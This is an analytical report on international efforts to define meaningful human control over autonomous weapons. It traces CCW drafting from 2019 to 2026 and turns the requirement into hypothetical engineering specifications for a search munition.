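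The exception can also permit a dangerous weapon. The five conditions require a submunition to engage a single object, but they don't require it to recognise whether the object is military. Older models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, according to Jenzen-Jones.

Existing designs seem to have shaped the definition more than it shaped them. German engineers began work on the SMArt 155 in 1989, and the German army had it by about 2000, eight years before the Convention. The SMArt 155's makers later announced another production run, to begin in 2024. The CBU-105's manufacturer no longer sells it, although the United States never joined the Convention. Negotiators who set limits for autonomous weapons will probably also start from the weapons their armed forces already own.

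The United States preferred to limit the failure rate. In 2008 it announced that from 2019 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. A failure rate is more closely related to the harm than a weight in kilograms is, but it is harder to verify because, as Jenzen-Jones notes, munitions may perform worse on the battlefield than in manufacturers' tests. The Pentagon abandoned the deadline in 2017.

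### Defining blindness

The CCW's Protocol IV of 1995 prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, and it equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200, measured using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read a letter that a person with normal sight can read from 200 feet.

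This figure has gaps too. The definition would not cover a laser designed to leave people with slightly better vision than 20/200, or one that destroyed the sight of only one eye. But it is hard to think of a harmless weapon that the Protocol forbids, because the figure corresponds to an injury that almost nobody wants to defend inflicting, while the 30-minute figure for the search munition doesn't correspond to any injury.

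An optician can measure 20/200 vision, but a laser engineer cannot design directly to that threshold and has to work out which combinations of beam power, distance and exposure would cause that much damage. The same beam may only dazzle a driver 300 metres away but permanently injure someone standing next to the laser.

In October 1995, the month states adopted the Protocol, the Pentagon cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser. Later designers concentrated on "dazzlers", which temporarily overwhelm a person's vision. Some dazzlers have a rangefinder that switches off the beam when somebody is too close. The treaty defines its ban by the injury and does not mention rangefinders, so engineers were free to find their own way to avoid that injury. This worked because they could measure what their lasers did to an eye.

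These treaties suggest which parts of human control a number could sensibly cover. Iron content and battery life depend on the manufacturer and vary little between a desert and a town. The reliability of the search munition's timer is similar, so a treaty could require that no more than one munition in a thousand keeps searching after its set time. That figure comes from the mines protocol and might well be too lenient. The time the commander should set depends on the place, so a single number is much less likely to suit every launch.

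### Combining figures with judgment

A treaty can use more than one form of rule. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* combines several, and each would apply differently to the search munition.

**A standard with listed factors.** *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* requires "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians and lists circumstances to consider, including the effects on the local population, possible protective measures such as fencing and warning signs, the availability of alternatives, and military needs. A similar list for the search munition might include the number of civilians in the area, how quickly the commander's information goes out of date, what the operator can see, and how reliable the link is. Reviewers would still have to decide how to weigh a poor video image against an empty desert. But they would not each have to work out which factors matter, and two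 reviewers who disagreed could at least identify the factor they disagreed about.

In the earlier calculation, suppose that the list raises the cost of agreement from 20 to 40 units and lowers the cost of each review from 5 to 3. Leaving mistakes aside, the standard with a list then has the lowest total cost between 10 and 30 reviews. The bare standard costs least below 10 reviews, and the rule costs least above 30.

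The 30-day limit on hand-laid mines does not apply inside a fenced and guarded area. The Protocol also has a more specific exception for mines that throw fragments in one direction, over an arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may use these without a fence for up to 72 hours if they stay close to the mines and monitor the area well enough to keep civilians out.

A treaty might similarly limit the search munition to 30-minute searches unless soldiers have closed the area and are watching it. That would permit the two-hour search of the desert, and an army could choose between a shorter search and more supervision. "Closed" would have doubtful cases, but fewer than "meaningful", since a reviewer can ask who is guarding which roads. This resembles the "if-then" rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed.

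A treaty can combine a general standard with firm prohibitions. The Protocol prohibits attaching booby-traps to children's toys, medical supplies or the dead, however careful the soldier is. Its general duty to take precautions applies to everything these prohibitions leave open. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise prohibit munitions that cannot end their own search, and require meaningful human control over the rest.

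Combining a time limit with a general standard can prohibit unacceptable searches that the limit alone would allow. A ten-minute search of a suburb complies with the limit but can still violate the standard. The limit can therefore be generous, because it only has to exclude searches that hardly anyone would defend. A six-hour limit, for example, would forbid few harmless launches.

Engineers may assume that any weapon within the limit is permitted. If the treaty prohibits searches longer than six hours, a manufacturer may advertise a munition that searches for five hours as compliant, and an overworked reviewer may accept that. To prevent this, the treaty would have to state that meeting the limit doesn't establish meaningful human control.

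The Protocol puts its figures for iron content and self-destruction in a technical annex, apart from the main duties. An annex is useful for figures that new technology may make outdated, but only if states can change it. The parties meet every year and consider technological developments, but they have no quick way to amend the annex, and an amendment under the CCW binds only the states that accept it.

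The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. Its parties agreed to add novichok agents in November 2019, about 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning, and the change took effect for all of them in June 2020 without separate ratification. A state that worries about being bound may refuse to give other states such power over its weapons. In the CCW, it would probably insist on a veto over any change to the annex.

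### How much certainty a criminal charge needs

A requirement can be vaguer in a weapon review than in a criminal trial. If a reviewer doubts that the search munition leaves its operator enough control, they can ask for another trial, approve a shorter search or send the design back. These decisions may be expensive, but they don't send anyone to prison. At a criminal trial, the commander has already launched the weapon, and it would be unfair to convict them when it is unclear whether the operator had enough control. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court therefore requires judges to interpret an ambiguous definition of a crime in favour of the accused.

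International law already uses a narrower version of a standard to decide criminal liability. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is "excessive", but under the Rome Statute it is a crime only if the attacker launches it intentionally, knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive". If the expected harm is excessive but not clearly so, states can criticise the attack and armed forces can discipline those responsible, but the International Criminal Court can't convict them for it.

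The mines protocol separates technical limits from criminal punishment more sharply. It requires states to ensure criminal penalties for people who violate it in an armed conflict and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians. A manufacturer does not fall under that provision merely because 11 per cent of its mines fail to self-destruct, rather than the permitted 10.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the same approach. If a commander orders a technician to disable the munition's timer, knowing it will then search a crowded town, and civilians die, a prosecutor could rely on a prohibition that the commander can't have misunderstood. If another commander lets the munition search farmland for eleven minutes because they honestly think their control is still meaningful, that could be a reason to shorten the next search, but a poor basis for a conviction.

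## Drafting the requirement as treaty text

The Group of Governmental Experts also combined a general duty with a list of measures for carrying it out. Its texts became more specific for several years, but in the last week of talks a few governments insisted on removing provisions that engineers and reviewers could have used.

| Text | Name of the requirement | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Human-machine interaction | Factors to consider, such as the operational context |
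| Rolling text, to December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Five measures in the December version |
| Draft report, July 2026 | Human judgement and control | Four measures, plus requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| Final report, September 2026 | Control and human judgment | Measures for exercising both, without those four requirements |

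### From guiding principles to a rolling text

The United States helped draft the eleven guiding principles of 2019, according to the Lieber Institute. None required human control over a weapon's choice of targets. The closest was a principle that "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complied with international law. An engineer who writes the search munition's target profile is interacting with the machine, so a state could claim to satisfy this principle without giving the operator any control after launch.

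According to Digital Watch, the Group said in 2023 that states could limit the types of target and the duration and geographical scope of an operation, among other things. The search munition's 30 minutes and 100 square kilometres are limits of this kind. The Group had therefore agreed on several of the quantities that matter before the chair began drafting, but not on any values for them.

The rolling text then went through many versions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes drafts from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. More followed in December 2025 and June 2026, and the chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026, according to UNODA. The wording could change within a day. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes how delegates in September 2025 discussed the chair's new definition of the weapons on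 Thursday and different wording from the ICRC on Friday.

In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) still counted the definition and human control among the main disagreements after that session, and thought the Group might not reach consensus.

### "Context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful"

Through 2025 the chair's drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" makes it explicit that the munition may need closer supervision over a suburb than over an empty desert, which readers have to infer from "meaningful". But like the American term "appropriate", it doesn't rule out control in name only.

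The phrase also combined the American word "judgement" with the campaigners' word "control". The chair circulated a background paper on the combination in 2025, and the United States questioned the paper's apparent premise that the concept was well settled, according to Reaching Critical Will.

The American complaint about treating "judgement" and "control" as a single package has a real basis. Suppose a munition has no abort link, but its commander has studied the area for an hour. The commander's careful judgement might make up for the missing link if judgement and control form one standard, but not if they are separate requirements. The phrase allows either reading. Separating the two words would have made the text clearer, but it could also have produced a stricter rule than the United States wanted.

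Russia goes further and wants each state to choose its own forms of control, so no adjective would resolve its objection. Israel later joined the United States in asking for a different word order.

### The five measures of December 2025

The version of 18 December 2025, from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), states that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. States "should" ensure it through five measures, "inter alia", so the list is not exhaustive. The measures "must be taken into account" in the design, development and use of the weapons, but a government could take a measure into account and still decide against it.

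Under the first measure, a responsible chain of command operates the weapon and a human assesses the legal obligations. States also ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". A reviewer of the search munition could ask which officer makes the legal assessment, and could reject the munition if its software does so instead. The draft did not specify when the officer must make the assessment, so doing it at launch would probably be enough.

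The second measure is that the people responsible for using the weapon can "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The reviewer therefore knows which limits to check but not how strict they must be, because the draft contained no figures. Including the number of engagements is useful because an army that launches twelve munitions in succession, to get round a limit on how long each may search, would also have to justify up to twelve strikes.

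The third measure is the most useful to an engineer. The system must not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Software would fail if it extended the search to an hour because it had found no radar, or if it learned in flight to attack weather radars. It is unclear whether smaller changes, such as one extra minute of searching, are significant, but an engineer can avoid the question by not letting the software change any of the parameters.

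Under the fourth measure, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Scholarly definitions disagree on whether a person must always be able to call off an attack. The "and/or" means that the measure does not require this, so a munition without an abort link complies if it destroys itself when its search ends. To require it, the text would have to say "and" instead of "and/or".

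Under the fifth measure, states should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects". The wording is odd because the legal term is "military objectives". A civilian lorry carrying soldiers is a military objective during the journey, but it is unclear whether it is a military object. The ICRC reads the provision as limiting targets to objectives that are military by nature, and traces the same rule to a sub-item in the May 2025 version. The search munition complies on either reading because it targets only air-defence radars.

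Other parts of the December text contained provisions that bear on nominal control. Under these provisions, states should test the weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use, and train their operators. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. These provisions are more useful to an engineer than the word "meaningful", and they address the main reason for including that word, which was the operator who approves every strike by reflex.

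### What the July draft kept and added

In January 2026 the chair presented CCW observer states and organisations with his latest changes. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reported cautious optimism there and some remaining concerns. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) reported that Belgium warned in March against deleting paragraphs merely to reach consensus.

The draft report of July placed the requirement in paragraph 36, with measures in subparagraphs (a) to (d). Bonnie Docherty summarised them for delegates in a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026):

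- a responsible chain of command, in which a person checks the weapon's use against the law and ethical concerns
- limits on how large an operation may be, what it may attack, where, for how long and how often
- a guarantee that the targets and mission parameters change only if a person changes them
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

These are close to the first four measures from December, but without the restriction to military objects. The ICRC called the four measures "practical operational guidance" and insisted that states keep this level of detail.

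Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The search munition would be predictable if its users could foresee what it would do when it detected two radars side by side, and reliable if it did what they foresaw nearly every time. It would be traceable if investigators could reconstruct afterwards what it detected and when, and explainable if somebody could say which features of the signal led it to attack.

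The ICRC linked these qualities to paragraph 32, which prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. A commander who doesn't know how the munition reacts to two radars cannot anticipate its effects. Paragraph 39(c) therefore gave engineers a way to help the commander meet this legal duty.

The words "reliability", "predictability" and "traceability" were in the July draft, which delegates had in front of them when the last session opened. None of them appears in the December 2025 text, so Brazil's delegate was not quite right to say later that every earlier version had included them.

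The July draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, and both the ICRC and Human Rights Watch wanted it to. The ICRC added reasons that have little to do with how well a commander controls a weapon. Police forces might use such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and armed groups and criminals might acquire them. The ICRC also wanted the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature restored as a further measure in paragraph 36.

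Neither organisation made its support depend on these additions or on the word "meaningful". Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and left the missing prohibition for later negotiations. She did ask for one wording change in paragraph 36, so that "human" would clearly apply to both "judgment" and "control".

### The last week

Delegates had about 30 hours left when the final session opened on 31 August. The chair reminded them of their mandate to formulate a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. A campaigner from the South Korean group PEACEMOMO who attended described the week in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*.

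By one account, the sharpest dispute over human control concerned word order. The United States wanted to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported the change, while Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted to keep the original order. Egypt's delegate argued that control is meaningful only if there is judgment behind it. If "control" came first, a state might claim to comply just by fitting the machine with a safety device.

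The draft text uses the new word order, although Docherty had asked for the opposite. As a result, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". For the search munition, a timer that ends the search after 30 minutes might then count as control even though no person is watching.

Ireland and Norway spent several days pressing for an extra sentence that partly fixes the problem. It begins, "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement", and adds that they must determine and carry out the measures needed to comply with humanitarian law. A timer may therefore end a munition's search, but a person must decide that a timer is enough for the area being searched. This is a real duty but not a right to intervene, because the person can fulfil it entirely before launch.

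The chair, Turkey and the campaigners all left out "context-appropriate" when they referred to the adopted requirement, so that adjective seems to have been dropped too. Without an adjective, the amount of control required depends on its purpose, which is compliance with the law. A reviewer no longer has to define "meaningful" but must judge how much control the law already requires of a commander, and states disagree about that.

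Other changes removed whole requirements. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. In its account, the final report:

- contains no references to design and development
- covers only humanitarian law, where the drafts had covered all international law
- omits ethical considerations
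- omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The chair also deleted a paragraph under which states would not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In December the paragraph read that states "shall refrain" from doing so, with exceptions for training and for developing countermeasures. South Korea wanted a further exception for research and development. According to OhmyNews, the chair explained that delegations could not agree whether to make the paragraph an obligation or a recommendation. Germany, Austria, Ireland, Chile, New Zealand, Belgium and Brazil each put their regret on record.

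The engineer loses most from these changes. According to UNODA, the research institute SIPRI had pointed out at a side event in March that procurement is when officials specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that a system works. If the requirement no longer mentions design, a ministry can buy the search munition and leave the army to work out how to control it later, when an abort link or a better screen is hard to add.

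The closed-door talks on the last day continued until about three in the morning. The official date of adoption is still 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of treating a deadline as not yet passed while talks continue.

### Which weapons the requirement covers

Delegates also argued about whether the definition should refer to "the specific group of targets" or a "group of specific targets". The wording matters because the definition excludes weapons whose users have already determined such a group. In the OhmyNews account, Pakistan's delegate feared that a state could describe a group by a data profile, such as people in uniform who carry weapons, let the machine select targets from that group, and still deny that the weapon was autonomous. The ICRC, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh joined Pakistan in asking for "group of specific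 targets", but the final text kept "the specific group of targets".

The campaigner concluded that this could allow indiscriminate killing. That seems too pessimistic, because before adoption the chair recorded an understanding that keeps weapons such as the search munition, whose users name only a category of target, within the definition. But the chair gave this explanation in a speech, and a government that wants to exclude its own munition will probably quote the ambiguous words in the report instead.

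The choice of verbs causes similar trouble. The December definition covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention. A manufacturer might say that its munition doesn't identify anything, because people told it what to look for. The December text addresses this argument by adding that a system still falls within the definition when a human sets the target's parameters. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that neither identification nor selection is ever fully automatic, because people have already narrowed down the possible targets by operational and legal criteria. He would define the weapons by how the operator and the system divide the work, and give less weight to whether "and" or "or" joins the verbs.

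### Turkey's understanding

Before the report was adopted, Turkey's delegate read out the understandings on which his government was willing to join the consensus, and the chair agreed to put them on record. According to the United Nations transcript, one was that the report sets no new standard of control, and the others dealt with specific paragraphs.

Turkey declared that the paragraphs containing the word "must" reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only as far as it already has those obligations. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the paragraph on legal reviews would add nothing to its existing obligations. Turkey added that accepting the text did not mean accepting that these duties bind every state under customary law.

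A Turkish reviewer and, say, an Austrian one could therefore read the same sentence as imposing different duties when they review the same munition. Redrafting the sentence around the word "must" will not prevent this if states record different understandings of whom it binds.

Turkey also stated that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". This suggests that the rule about mission parameters remained in the final text. Turkey's reading is sensible for navigation, since the search munition should be able to fly round a thunderstorm without further human approval. "Self-protection" is less clear. It could mean changing course when a radar begins to track the munition, which few people would object to, or it could mean attacking whatever threatens the munition. In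 the second case, the commander would need to know before launch what might trigger an attack.

In two further understandings, Turkey opposed using the Group's work as a step towards a legally binding instrument and did not want the text to require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Without some sharing, other states would find it hard to check whether a munition changes its own mission parameters.

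### What a reviewer can now decide

The table applies the four measures in paragraph 36 as they stood when the last session opened. The reviewer is assumed to follow them voluntarily, because the elements are not yet binding.

| Question about the search munition | "Meaningful human control" alone | Paragraph 36 |
|---|---|---|
| May software alone judge whether a strike is lawful? | Probably not | No, a human must be able to assess it |
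| May the munition extend its own search? | Unclear | Not without a human |
| May it operate with no limit on time, area or number of strikes? | Probably not | No |
| May it operate without an abort link? | Depends on the sense of "control" | Probably yes, if it neutralises itself |
| Is 400 square kilometres too large? | Unclear | Still unclear |
| May it search for armed people instead? | Unclear | Not prohibited by these measures |

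The reviewer gains most on the second question, because two reviewers can inspect the software and agree whether it can lengthen the search, even if they disagree on other points. On the fourth question, the December wording would make the "yes" definite, while Docherty's summary of the July draft is slightly less clear about whether it is enough for a machine to neutralise itself.

On the fifth, the reviewer now knows that area matters but not how much is too much. The measures also don't cover what the operator sees or how many munitions one operator watches. Several verdicts under the scholarly definitions depended on those facts.

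Suppose trials show that the munition occasionally attacks an airport radar and its engineers can't explain why. Under the July draft, the reviewer could have objected directly that the munition was neither predictable nor explainable. After the September deletions, the reviewer has to argue, from the general prohibition, that the commander could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. This will usually lead to the same conclusion if an airport is nearby. But if the army promises to use the munition only in the desert, the objection largely disappears and the unexplained fault stays in the weapon.

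Sari divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal character, and individuation, which means singling out the actual object of the attack. A commander who launches the search munition can do some of the first three in advance. Staff can collect reports of radars in the area, weigh those reports and conclude that this type of radar is a military objective. But the munition selects the particular radar by itself, and Sari holds that the duty applies to the actual person or object selected. If he is right, a general assessment of mobile radars does not satisfy the duty, and the reviewer must ask how anyone verifies the radar that the munition finds.

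Delegates had a way to discover such gaps while they were still drafting. According to UNODA, UNIDIR held four morning workshops during the last session where delegates could apply humanitarian law to realistic hypothetical uses of autonomous weapons. The same exercise would work for draft wording. If Turkey and Austria had each written down whether paragraph 36 permits a munition with no abort link, they would have quickly learned whether they agreed on what the paragraph means or only on its wording.

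### Did specification answer the charge of vagueness?

The result supports those who always said that "meaningful human control" was a starting point for negotiation. Governments could not agree on an adjective for human control, but they did agree to a text about chains of command, mission parameters and control over the weapon. Liu's doubt about consensus proved unfounded. Campaigners were ready to accept a draft without their own phrase because it included the measures in paragraph 36. The members of the CCW have now adopted a partial description of human control, so it is hard to maintain that nobody could ever say what it involves.

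The less favourable reading is that states agreed because the text had come to require less. The OhmyNews article argues this about South Korea, which helped to build the consensus and, in the campaigner's view, to lower the standard it set. South Korea read the measures as examples from which a state may choose, which would let a state leave out the inconvenient ones. At a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but still called the agreed elements a solid basis for further work.

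A comparison with the earlier drafts can exaggerate the loss, because those drafts bound nobody and the December version was headed by a warning that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. But the same heading also stated that the Group had "provisionally found consensus" on the formulations. Delegations had therefore gone along for months with some of the wording they later rejected, such as the references to ethical considerations and to design.

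Both readings are right about different parts of the text. The requirement became clearer about what a commander does with a finished weapon but weaker on how engineers should build one. The four deleted qualities were the part of the July draft most closely connected to design. Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation for their deletion. Although "reliable" has no threshold either, the drafters could have kept the word and told states to set a failure rate for each weapon before testing it.

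A delegation that considered the remaining measures too vague could also have proposed figures or a procedure for setting them. The disputes in the last week were mostly about whether to include a duty, whom it should bind and which word should come first.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the Group would continue. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's 128 full members. Austria had warned before the conference that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing.

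A majority is not enough under the consensus rule. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, as The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week, and the final negotiations lasted past four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November.

The conference agreed on the word "develop" in the new mandate because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A mandate to negotiate would have implied a treaty, whereas states can develop an instrument that is only a political declaration. The conference's Swiss president expected the work to clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

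Under the mandate, the Group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before.

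The Group can still restore predictability and reliability to the text or add a prohibition on targeting people. It will need consensus for each change and for any recommendation to make the text binding.

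## Turning the requirement into design specifications

The Group's final text no longer mentions design, so a ministry that orders the search munition must work out what human control requires of the hardware and software. Engineers often start with a requirement as vague as "safe" or "easy to use" and break it into narrower ones until they can test each one. This works for much of meaningful human control, but several of the resulting numbers depend on judgements that engineers have no special authority to make.

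### What engineers ask of a requirement

The international standard for this work is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018). It defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need, with its constraints and conditions, in a "very specific, precise and unambiguous manner". Modern Requirements, a company that sells requirements software, lists nine characteristics that the standard expects of each requirement, including that it be necessary, unambiguous, verifiable and singular (covering exactly one action or capability).

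*Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), calls a requirement unambiguous if all its intended readers can interpret it in only one way. It calls a requirement verifiable if someone can show, to the approving authority's satisfaction, that the system meets it. *Writing Good Requirements* (2021), from Louisiana's space grant consortium (LaSPACE), says this can be done by examination, analysis, test or demonstration, and warns that nobody can verify a statement containing a subjective word such as "easy".

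Suppose the contract for the search munition states, "The system shall be under meaningful human control." The word "control" makes this sentence ambiguous, and nobody can test it as written. It also isn't a singular requirement, because it covers the commander's information, the operator's time, the abort link and responsibility for mistakes all at once.

The requirement also describes only the weapon, but meaningful human control is a relation between people, technology and context, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out. An army could lose control of a flawless munition by giving it to an untrained crew. Standard 29148 partly solves this by letting engineers treat operators, with their knowledge, skills and procedures, as elements of the system. The contract can then set requirements for the crew as well as the munition.

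The alternatives to "meaningful human control" are no better as engineering requirements. INCOSE's list of vague adjectives to avoid includes "appropriate", "adequate", "sufficient", "effective" and "reasonable", but not "meaningful". "Appropriate levels of human judgment" therefore breaks the rule more clearly than the phrase it is supposed to improve on. INCOSE also discourages open-ended lists and slashes, so the "inter alia" and "and/or" in the December 2025 rolling text go against its guidance too.

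The phrase can still have a place in an engineering project. INCOSE separates needs, which are what people expect of a system, from the requirements that engineers agree to build to. Testers verify a finished system against its requirements and validate it by checking whether it meets the needs. Standard 29148 calls a higher-level requirement the parent of the narrower ones that engineers derive from it. If meaningful human control is the parent, engineers don't have to test it directly, but they do have to show that each derived requirement contributes to it, and somebody must decide whether those requirements are enough. INCOSE would still prefer a clearer parent, because it applies its rule against vague words to needs too.

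### From human decisions to numbers

One workable procedure has five steps:

1. Name the decisions that people must be able to make.
2. For each decision, list the information and time that the person needs.
3. Limit the targets, area, duration and number of strikes so that the information remains good enough.
4. Specify what the operator sees and how the operator can stop an attack.
5. Give each requirement a test and a pass mark.

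At least two decisions matter for the search munition. The commander decides whether to launch it into a particular area, and the operator decides whether to abort a particular strike. A third decision, whether to change the mission after launch, needs little more than software that blocks unauthorized changes. All the figures below are invented, but the calculations show how to derive one number from another.

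To decide whether to abort, the operator has to learn whether there are civilians near the radar. Suppose that 95 per cent of the judgements crews make in trials take 14 seconds or less. The munition's image takes 1 second to reach the operator, the abort command takes 1 second to return, and the munition needs 2 seconds to break off:

1 + 14 + 1 + 2 = 18 seconds

With a margin of 2 seconds, the munition must send its image at least 20 seconds before impact. At 50 metres per second, it will then be a kilometre from the radar, so its camera must be able to show people at that distance. The image must also include everyone the warhead might hurt. If it might hurt anyone within 100 metres of the radar, the image must cover a width of 200 metres. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel then covers about 10 centimetres, and a person half a metre across is about five pixels wide. If crews overlook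 people that small, the engineers need a better camera or a slower munition.

By the same calculation, the operator's control ends 3 seconds before impact, because an abort command sent after that arrives too late to stop the strike.

The commander's decision depends on information that goes out of date. Suppose staff officers have found no civilians in the search area or in a margin around it. That finding stays good until somebody from beyond the margin could reach the search area:

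longest search = width of the margin ÷ speed of civilian traffic

With traffic at 40 kilometres an hour, a 5-kilometre margin allows a search of seven and a half minutes. A half-hour search needs a 20-kilometre margin, so the staff would have to survey about 2,160 square kilometres to use the munition in an area of 100. If soldiers close the roads, civilians can only arrive on foot, at perhaps 5 kilometres an hour, and a 2.5-kilometre margin is enough for the same search. This formula lets the time limit vary from place to place, which a single figure in a treaty cannot do. The formula doesn't help if civilians already live in the search area, where the commander has to rely much more on the operator.

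The area limit must allow for navigation errors. If jamming can put the munition 200 metres off course, its software must keep it at least 200 metres inside the boundary the commander chose. The munition can then search a square 9.6 kilometres on a side, or about 92 square kilometres.

The number of munitions matters because one operator can't judge two strikes at once. If four munitions each find a radar at a random moment during the half-hour, the chance that the final 20 seconds of at least two will overlap is about one in eight. With eight munitions, it is nearly one in two. Limiting the number makes an overlap less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the engineers also have to make a second munition wait until the operator has finished with the first.

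### Thirteen requirements for the search munition

LaSPACE advises engineers to drop any requirement if nothing important could go wrong without it. Each requirement below is worth keeping by that test. Without the seventh, for example, an operator might be watching one strike while another munition hits a radar beside a clinic.

| No. | Requirement | Test | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
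| 1 | The munition shall attack no more than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian radars it detects | Play 3,000 recorded civilian signals to its sensor and see whether it starts any attack | Value judgement |
| 2 | The control station shall reject any search time longer than the surveyed margin divided by the speed of local traffic | Enter times above and below the limit | Law for the purpose, measurement for the speed |
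| 3 | The munition shall stay at least 200 metres inside the commander's boundary, by its own navigation | Fly it while jamming its navigation | Engineering |
| 4 | The control station shall release no more munitions than the number of strikes the commander has authorised | Authorise four strikes and try to release a fifth munition | Law, with a number from the commander |
| 5 | The munition shall send an image of the target at least 20 seconds before impact | Time the images in flight trials | Engineering, after a value judgement about how many crew judgements to allow for |
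| 6 | The image shall show everything within 100 metres of the target | Place markers at that distance | Engineering, after a value judgement about how much risk of injury counts |
| 7 | Munitions with the same operator shall start their final 20 seconds at least 20 seconds apart | Switch on two radars at the same moment | Engineering, from requirement 5 |
| 8 | The munition shall break off within 2 seconds of receiving an abort command | Send commands at different points in the attack | Engineering |
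| 9 | The munition shall break off if it has received no signal from the control station for 2 seconds | Jam the link during an attack | Value judgement for the rule, engineering for the figure |
| 10 | At least 999 in 1,000 munitions shall disarm themselves within a minute of the end of the search | Run the timer and fuse 3,000 times on a bench without a failure | Value judgement |
| 11 | The munition shall reject any change to its targets, area or search time that lacks the commander's code | Have a hostile team try to change them | None needed |
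| 12 | The control station shall record every image, signal and command to the nearest tenth of a second | Reconstruct a trial from the record alone | Engineering |
| 13 | Trained crews shall abort in time in at least 48 of 50 trial attacks with civilians near the target | Run the trials with the crews who will use the weapon | Value judgement |

Three thousand trials without a failure give roughly 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Running that many trials is practical on a test bench but hardly practical in flight.

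Under requirement 9, the munition takes 2 seconds to detect a lost link and 2 more to break off, so it cannot react in time to jamming that starts less than 4 seconds before impact. Requirement 13 overlaps with requirements 5 and 6, because a crew can hardly abort in time if the picture arrives late or is too narrow. INCOSE advises against dictating a design without a good reason, which favours requirement 13 because it leaves the manufacturer free to help the crew in some other way, for example with a second drone. But the ministry learns the crew's score only once there is a working system to test, whereas engineers can use the 20 seconds and the 100 metres from the start.

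### Who can supply the values?

Engineers can set the 200 metres in requirement 3 by measuring how far the munition drifts, and they can calculate the spacing in requirement 7 from requirement 5. They can defend both figures without discussing the ethics of war.

Several requirements exist because of the law, but hardly any of their numbers come from it. On the ICRC's reading, the commander has to foresee and assess every strike the munition might make, so the control station should not release more munitions than the commander has considered. The law doesn't set that number. Requirement 11 implements one of the measures in paragraph 36, which isn't binding yet.

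The rest need a value judgement. Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilian objects and permits no particular error rate, although it does not treat every honest mistake as a violation. Copied into a contract, the prohibition would require that the munition never attack a civilian radar, which no number of successful trials could confirm. INCOSE tells engineers to avoid absolutes such as "never" because no system can achieve them. But an engineer who writes "1 in 1,000" has decided how often the munition may attack a civilian radar it detects, such as an airport's. If an army launched 5,000 munitions a year and one in ten detected a civilian radar, they would attack about one such radar every two years. A minister should have to sign for that figure, because the public can hold a minister responsible for it.

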